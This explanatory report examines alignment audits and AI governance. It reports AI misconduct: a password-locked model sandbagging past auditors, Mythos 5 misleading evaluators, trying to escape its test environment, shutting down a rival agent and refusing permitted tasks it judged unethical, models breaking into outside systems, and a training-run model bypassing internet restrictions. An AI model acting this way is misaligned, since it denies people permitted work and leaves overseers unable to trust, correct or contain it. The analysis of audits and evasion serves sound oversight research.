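The sandbagger the auditors missed, Cedar, was a large model trained to imitate a much smaller one unless a password appeared at the start of its input. Its wrong answers looked natural because they closely resembled a real, weaker model's mistakes. The auditors read its transcripts, tried prompts meant to improve its performance, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and the auditors caught it after a different prompt raised its score by 8 percentage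 points.

The models that weren't sandbagging had other traits that made them look as if they were. One was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, which made it seem suspiciously weak for its size. Another used many double negatives, which confused linear probes for deception, as the organisers had expected. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

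In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Taylor and colleagues found that a single worked example of a test question was enough to bring out Cedar's full ability, and the auditors raised their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The auditors also cleared one of the sound models. But they became less suspicious of Oak and missed it, and they still wrongly suspected the other two sound models.

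An ordinary audit might raise fewer false alarms, because the organisers designed these models to mislead auditors even though they weren't sandbagging. But auditors still missed one sandbagger in the simpler practice round, where the organisers made little effort to fool anyone.

Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. After the game, training on one correct example restored both sandbaggers' full performance on every task where they had been holding back. The training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was an unreliable test for sandbagging. That matters little to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution, though a model that sandbags to serve its own goals might resist it.

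### Is the auditor weak, or the method?

Failures like these can happen because the auditor doesn't make good use of the evidence the tools produce, or because the tools produce nothing useful, in which case even an excellent auditor would fail. The first problem should shrink as auditors get more time and AI agents become more capable, but the second needs new methods.

The auditors made three mistakes in the second phase of the sandbagging exercise, two of which more time might have prevented. They ran out of time to train any model on the hacking tasks or to train the padded model at all. Later analysis suggested that with this training, they would have caught Oak and probably become less suspicious of the padded model. The third mistake, about a sound model, would have been hard to avoid because training did raise that model's score on a science test.

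In AuditBench, much of the weakness came from the agent's poor use of its tools. When it had text completion without a helper, it never used the tool in two thirds of its runs. Even when a tool produced a good clue, the agent sometimes failed to follow it up. One model had been made to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Summaries from Petri described this plainly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

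Pooling the findings of many investigators also roughly tripled Anthropic's success rate in 2025, without any new tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current agent would probably beat AuditBench's published scores.

It is less clear how much a better agent would help with the hardest group of models, where the extra tools added almost nothing to ordinary chat. Researchers could find out by asking someone who already knows the answer whether the tools' output contains any useful clues. If it does, the fault lies with the auditor rather than the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI judge this way while developing their tools, and found that clues in the output often didn't lead to successful audits. But a clue is much easier to recognise for someone who knows the answer. An auditor has to think of the right hypothesis among thousands, so some evidence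 that looks obvious to the judge may be useless to the auditor.

Advances in AI would help the models being audited as well as the auditors. The target models in AuditBench were trained not to confess, but they had no plan for dealing with an auditor. If future models have one, testing stronger auditing agents on today's targets won't show whether auditors can still catch problems in the future models.

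### How companies rate the models they use

Audits of production models can't be checked against a known correct answer, so companies argue for a conclusion about risk and summarize it in a verbal rating. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The rating covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company.

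The change followed tests in which Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. It also shut down a rival agent when several had to compete in a shared workspace, and refused tasks it was allowed to do because it judged them unethical. Anthropic had set up extreme situations to provoke such behavior, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use.

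"Low" is therefore an estimate of expected harm, and the auditors may still have found problems. The estimate depends on whether the model is misaligned, what it could do without being caught, and whether safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses these separately, arguing that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, that the known misalignment would do little harm, and that the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the remaining risk.

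The claim in Anthropic's report that relies most on alignment audits is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment itself. It describes the conclusion from each line as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Drawing a stronger overall conclusion is reasonable if the four could fail independently, but they overlap. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the audits of those models were right, and a model able to recognise tests could undermine both that experience and the new assessment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

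The best figures on evaluation awareness from the past year suggest that models can often tell tests from real work. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, all six OpenAI models were much more likely to remark on being tested during tests than during real use. These figures count only written remarks, so they would miss any model that noticed a test without saying so, and they will become less informative if models' written reasoning gets harder to read.

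The figures don't show how much awareness weakens an audit. The six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so their awareness wasn't making them look better than they were. To correct a miss rate for evaluation awareness, researchers would need to know how much less often a misaligned model misbehaves when it recognises an alignment audit. Measuring this requires a misaligned model that adjusts its behaviour, and as Smith and colleagues noted, no one has a confirmed natural example.

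Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Small decisions about test design, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can change the result.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity, or detection power, of the alignment assessment, because it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. The reviewers were well placed to judge the argument. According to the full review by METR (2026), they saw five passages removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal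 critique, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

The review of the August report's misalignment section was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't find a fault that the company's own auditors missed.

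METR had much more access when it reviewed a different section, on the danger that AI systems will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is about capability, not alignment, but it shows that two assessors can accept the same overall rating and still disagree about a finding that is supposed to trigger action.

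The blogger thezvi sums up METR's response to the risk report as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. These positions are compatible. Even if the audit of a model's goals was poor, the model may pose little risk because it isn't capable of doing great damage or because safeguards would catch it. Agreement that the risk is low is therefore weak evidence that the audit works. It also becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, because the case for low risk then depends more on the audit.

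### What earlier assessments had found before the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. These events are a rough check on earlier assessments.

METR had already given a general warning. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study, run between mid-February and mid-March, of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. The attack on Hugging Face also involved agents doing serious things that nobody had authorised, though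 the scenario was different. METR's finding was about a whole class of systems, so OpenAI couldn't have used it to predict which model would cause trouble, or when.

Anthropic's own assessments had been more specific. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both alignment problems in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' abilities and behaviour. The audits had therefore detected the relevant traits, but they had not established how far a model with access to real systems would go, or led to sufficient precautions to stop it.

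Higher detection power would not have solved that problem. In the formulas for deciding whether to use a model, a flag is a yes-or-no result, but the auditors in this case needed to judge severity. Nearly every current model has some known fault, and a developer can't tell from a long list of faults which one will matter.

People disagree about whether the break-ins count as misalignment. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best explained by this mistake "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says it later retreated from this claim, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A separate incident at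 the AI Security Institute is harder to attribute to such a mistake, because testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took a series of unauthorised actions.

The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well because it thinks it is being tested. A model might also behave recklessly because it thinks so and assumes that nothing it affects is real. This is what happened with the models in the first group, if they believed what they were told. An auditor who sees such behaviour in a test may correctly dismiss it as an artefact of the test, but the model could still behave the same way on a real system that it mistakes for a test. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic is most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5.

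### Searching the records afterwards

Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 old test runs. Six runs had gone wrong, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six affected the same organisation. An auditor would need to examine about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that rare. But the models may have been much more likely to break in when they had the opportunity. Anthropic's count covers runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and nobody has published how many of those runs offered a real target.

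The search also missed a batch of records, which contained the fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The outside review was useful before it began, because preparing for it made Anthropic look through its records again.

The fourth incident was a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. It was already in Anthropic's records when METR questioned the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 in March, but neither organisation knew. The lack of known incidents in March was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. The break-in doesn't confirm METR's particular concern, though, since it went unnoticed because no one had looked in the right place, not because the model had recognised a test and behaved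 well. The August report also had a gap, because its coverage ended on 15 July, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, about two weeks before Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first selected the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

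This is one of the few checks on production models that can be scored against known cases, though there were only four. Finding all four is statistically compatible with missing about half of all such cases. The four were also alike, since they all took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The first pass would have screened out any case where a model caused harm without leaving signs of internet access. Because Claude did the final review, any blind spot it shares with the models under investigation could have affected the result.

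The incidents can't be used to calculate a miss rate for alignment audits, because they include only cases that did visible damage or left a trace that someone later searched for. There is no count of misaligned models that passed an audit and haven't yet had an opportunity to do harm. There is also no count of the faults that developers found and fixed before release, which would be needed to measure the audits' successes.

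## What would approval before deployment require of audits?

Under verify-then-deploy, a developer may not use a model until it has passed an audit. A similar rule already applies to aircraft in the United States, where no airline can fly a new type until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that AI regulation follow the FAA's example. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release if it judged from their assessment that the risks were unacceptable.

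The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Alignment audits are mainly relevant to loss of control.

Amodei previously supported only transparency laws. He feared that rules written before the risks were clear would create pointless work and miss the real dangers, and he says Anthropic's own voluntary policy has had this problem. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. But his earlier worry still partly applies to alignment, because nobody yet has a validated test that a legislature could write into law.

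### Who would submit, test and block

Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a more detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). It would regulate companies that train models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company below both financial thresholds would be exempt even if its model were dangerous.

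The developer would first test its own models for the four dangers. It would publish the results in a system card when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. It would also publish a report every six months on the risks from all its models, including any internal-only models that were substantially riskier than the ones it sold.

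An independent evaluator would then check this work. It would get access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted reports, and could ask the company questions. It would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, especially about the level of risk.

A government agency would read the reports and reviews, and could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
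- The evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

This procedure is weaker than the comparison with the FAA suggests. A developer could release a new model with only a system card it wrote itself, and the evaluator might not examine that model until the next six-monthly report. Anthropic also presents the blocking powers as optional and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version. Under a strict verify-then-deploy rule, the developer would have to wait for the evaluator's conclusion before each deployment. Anthropic's two triggers for a new system card,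 greater capability and weaker safeguards, could also trigger re-approval. A strict rule would need to include further training as a third trigger, because it can change a model's goals without making it more capable.

Anthropic's plan also sets no minimum detection power. If an evaluator finds nothing, the agency can intervene only by showing that the evaluator lacked time, access, independence or qualifications. A proposed limit would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. This guards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but it leaves nobody in the system responsible for catching what the evaluator misses.

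Developers might also look for the least demanding evaluator, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would disclose their financial ties and could draw funding from a common pool.

Random assignment would largely solve the shopping problem. The ratings are less convincing, because an evaluator can reason carefully in public and still miss most misaligned models. An agency could instead send each evaluator a mixture of sound models and models with planted faults, without revealing which were which, and publish the scores. A bad score would be a strong reason not to use an evaluator, although a good score on planted faults would not prove that it was reliable.

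### How many mistakes to expect

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, of which 10% are misaligned, and auditors catch 90% of the misaligned ones. Auditors would then approve an average of 0.2 misaligned models a year (20 × 10% × 10%), or one every five years. The chance of approving at least one in any five-year period is about 63%.

Detecting 90% of misaligned models is optimistic, given how auditors have done on planted faults. At 50%, one misaligned model would pass the audit every year. Many of these models might never do serious damage, but a regulator who promised the public that approved models were aligned would expect to be wrong within a few years.

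Auditors could catch more misaligned models by flagging anything suspicious, at the price of blocking more sound ones. The table gives three versions of an imaginary audit, applied to the same 20 models:

| Version of the audit | Detection power | False-alarm rate | Misaligned models approved a year | Sound models blocked a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 1 | 0.18 |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
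| Strict | 99% | 40% | 0.02 | 7.2 |

Moving from the moderate version to the strict one would, each year, prevent 0.18 misaligned approvals and block 6.3 more sound models. The move is worthwhile if approving a misaligned model does at least 35 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. The harm may not be that great for a model that helps with office work, but it seems it could easily be for one with access to power grids or to the training of its successors.

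How much a developer loses when a sound model is blocked depends mostly on how long the block lasts. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of the loss. The company stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays, and many tasks remained paused until engineers could move them to safer systems. No regulator required these measures, which suggests that OpenAI thought continuing without them would be worse.

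Letting developers appeal would block fewer sound models but approve more misaligned ones. Suppose a blocked model gets a second audit and is approved if it passes. If the two audits err independently, the moderate version would block only 0.045 sound models a year instead of 0.9, but misaligned approvals would nearly double, from 0.2 to 0.38. Evaluator shopping has the same effect. A developer that quietly tried three such evaluators and submitted the most favourable result would get 27% of its misaligned models approved instead of 10%. Extra attempts matter less when evaluators tend to miss the same models, since a model that one of them catches will usually fail with the others too. A sensible appeal would therefore examine the specific evidence behind the flag rather than just repeat the audit.

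### Safety cases for training

A safety case allows a model to be approved without the whole decision depending on one audit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a method from safety-critical industries that researchers are now adapting to frontier AI. The developer makes a claim, such as that a model won't cause serious harm in a particular use, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The evidence might include an alignment audit to support the claim that the model has no hidden goal, and tests of the computer network to support the claim that the model couldn't reach the internet even if it had such a goal.

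A reviewer can then ask what would happen to the argument if the audit were wrong. A mediocre audit may be enough if the network restrictions would prevent serious harm anyway. But if the argument depends on the model having good intentions, the audit needs the high detection power that the tolerance formula gives for large losses.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI took up this idea on 29 September 2026 in guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a scoring process rewards some of a model's outputs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the main recommendations are that developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep records that agents cannot alter, and automatically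 pause a run when a monitor raises a serious alarm.

OpenAI's recommendation most relevant to audits is to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block progress. Such a threshold would let a developer hold a model back because its tests were no longer informative, even if it had passed them all.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Engineers assessing a reactor can use well-understood physics and long records of how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for hidden goals, so the part of a safety case that depends on an alignment audit is likely to remain the weakest.

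By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The November agreements give some outsiders access to safety-case documents, but not the power to stop a model.

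### Why a gate at public release comes too late

The break-ins of 2026 all happened during tests, so none of them required a public release. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

Legislation can easily leave this period out. A July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party in commerce, except when the third party receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). If lawmakers tied an audit requirement to this definition, the requirement would not cover a company's own use of its models or the kind of testing in which the break-ins happened.

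Requiring approval before internal use would need a different trigger, because training produces a long series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and a developer can start using any of them without an announcement. Regulators could instead require a new approval whenever a model gained access to something important, such as the company's code, its internal network or the internet. Developers would also need to tell regulators about models the public doesn't know about.

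An alignment audit can be dangerous, because the auditor has to run the model and often has to give it tools. Someone would therefore have to check the model's containment before the audit started, without assuming that the model was aligned.

Auditors at this stage also have less evidence, since no records of internal use exist yet. One solution is to approve the model provisionally for a few closely watched tasks, then review the records before the developer expands its permissions. OpenAI's three stages work roughly like this, because the company relies more on alignment as a model gains wider access. The audit would likewise need more detection power as access widens.

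An internal gate would also require many more decisions. If developers used 100 distinct models internally for every 20 they released, the moderate audit would approve about one misaligned model a year for internal use and wrongly block four or five sound ones. Careful audits take time, as the AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise showed, but a company whose researchers are waiting for a new model will want a quick answer.

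Periodic assessment would be less burdensome. After its pilot study of four companies' internal agents, METR supported regular outside assessment of internal use. It judged that any rogue deployment those agents started would not have been very robust, but expected that to change within months. A developer could train a model, use it internally and replace it between two assessments, so periodic assessment would work better as a check on the company's own approval process than as a substitute for one.

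### Can auditors reach the evidence and report it?

A good audit method is of little use if auditors can't see the relevant evidence or can't report their findings to the people who decide whether to approve the model. Suppose an audit with full access catches 90% of misaligned models, but auditors get the evidence they need in only 80% of cases and can report their findings in only 80% of those. The system catches 90% × 80% × 80%, or about 58%, of misaligned models. In the example with 20 models a year, the number of misaligned models approved rises from 0.2 to about 0.85 a year.

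Both problems came up when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

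METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents when they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if the developer never asks it to be.

The companies made larger promises in September. On 12 September, Amodei pledged to embed evaluators inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. President Trump called it "morally binding",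 but it has no terms on how evaluators should work, what they may see or who chooses them.

Two people familiar with the negotiations over those terms told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

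### What Anthropic agreed to

METR got the broadest access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

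Anthropic has divided its evaluators into three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

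The largest sum goes to Anthropic's partnership with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic chose Faculty in September to test its models and try to make them misbehave. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. METR, by contrast, uses its own funding. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it hasn't worked with before, while they learn how its models work.

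More than 100 researchers signed a public letter on 18 September asking for stricter independence. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

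Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank doesn't choose them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs also objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He says six people at an AI company will spend most of their time trying to keep up with what they receive, and some of it will go unread.

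### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading models' internal workings. The terms, which thezvi quotes at length, vary a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
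| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | One training run at first | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential material and let assessors disclose major redactions |
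| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | A continuing collaboration | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

These arrangements include much of what an alignment auditor needs. For example, Apollo can query model checkpoints and see relevant training data, as well as the models' rewards and written reasoning. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports.

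But the assessors have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's researchers may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest others. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which is hard if the company chooses the employees.

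Apollo also can't publish anything based on its conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

The scope is also narrow. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is less extensive than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, recalls asking colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. Nathan Calvin, who has criticised both companies, thinks the projects are reasonable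 if they are a first step.

OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors already have access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, since the same organisations often work for several developers. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping model architecture off limits. The companies have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

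The concern about security is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But a trade secret may also be evidence about a model's alignment. The way a developer rewards its models, for example, is commercially valuable and also one of the best clues to what goals they might have learned. A company with sole control over redactions can use them to hide bad news as well as to protect secrets, and an outsider can't tell which it has done.

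An approval system could withhold approval when a developer doesn't provide information the auditor needs. If OpenAI declined to confirm something Apollo needed for its conclusion, the model would not pass until Apollo had settled the question another way. Anthropic's framework already includes a version of this rule, under which inadequate access is a ground for government action. Under the voluntary agreements, an assessor can only publish its complaint and hope that someone acts on it.

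### What the law requires so far

Existing laws mostly require developers to explain and document their safety work. California and New York have passed laws that require safety frameworks and system cards, according to Anthropic's short summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, as similar transparency legislation. A developer can comply with a disclosure law by describing its alignment tests and publishing the results, even if those tests would miss a well-hidden goal.

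Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself and can require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Such an evaluation could cover alignment, but the Act does not require a model to pass an alignment audit before release.

Both European and Californian law cover some internal use of AI models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with these laws. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released and, in some cases, of internal models that might circumvent oversight. The potential to circumvent oversight is close to what an alignment audit looks for.

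Lawmakers have also tried to regulate the auditors. In June 2026, the California legislators Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they were amending two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to create a system of verified independent auditors with known standards (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). Such rules can make auditors more competent and less dependent on the companies they assess. Their effect on detection power depends on whether the standards test how often auditors find faults or only check auditors' qualifications and working methods.

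In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill in June that would require independent safety audits and incident reports. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the bill would also override state laws on model development for three years. Anthropic opposes such an override unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice passed.

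States can also sue after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The risk of being sued gives developers a reason to look for faults early, but it doesn't require them to show that a model is aligned before they use it.

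## When can a developer bind itself to act on an audit result?

No law yet makes a developer wait until its model passes an alignment audit, so what happens after a bad result depends largely on what the developer has promised. Developers usually make these promises as if-then commitments, which name a possible finding and the action the developer will take if it occurs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would deploy it only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting such help, and would store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet these conditions would not deploy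 the model or even keep it.

### What a commitment has to specify

A usable commitment has six parts. The table applies them to an imaginary promise about alignment audits:

| Part | What the developer has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which finding counts | The model sabotages work and conceals it |
| Test | How to look for it | A two-week audit with access to training data |
| Action | What to do about it | Suspend all internal use |
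| Deadline | How quickly | Within 24 hours |
| Judge | Who decides whether the trigger has occurred | An embedded evaluator |
| Conditions for lifting | What ends the action | Engineers find the cause and retrain the model, and new auditors examine it |

Developers often can't run the ideal test. For the weapons example, Karnofsky's ideal test would give ordinary people basic equipment and access to the model, then compare their success at making a weapon with that of people without the model. Nobody could run this safely, so developers mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these questions is easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably far from dangerous. Karnofsky also recommends leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, instead of waiting until it is clearly present.

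A developer can also weaken a promise to pause by being vague about how quickly it must stop and what must happen before it resumes. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That delay would have broken a promise to stop within an hour, but OpenAI could have claimed that it kept a promise to stop "promptly". OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions, and only OpenAI could judge when those were sufficient.

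### The case for imperfect promises

Nobody yet knows enough to fill in all six parts well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that developers should make such promises anyway and revise them as they learn. The worst AI risks come from models that don't exist yet, so there are no incidents to count, and a mature understanding could take decades. Karnofsky thinks it is unrealistic to delay AI development until then, as some people propose, or to delay regulation, as others do. He compares early commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases partly to find out what is wrong with it.

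He accepts that such commitments will often lack a good explanation or justification. He suggests that critics focus less on rigour and more on how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it left open. If-then commitments can also appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because those who think dangerous models are coming soon can expect strong safeguards soon, and those who don't can expect to pay for little more than the tests.

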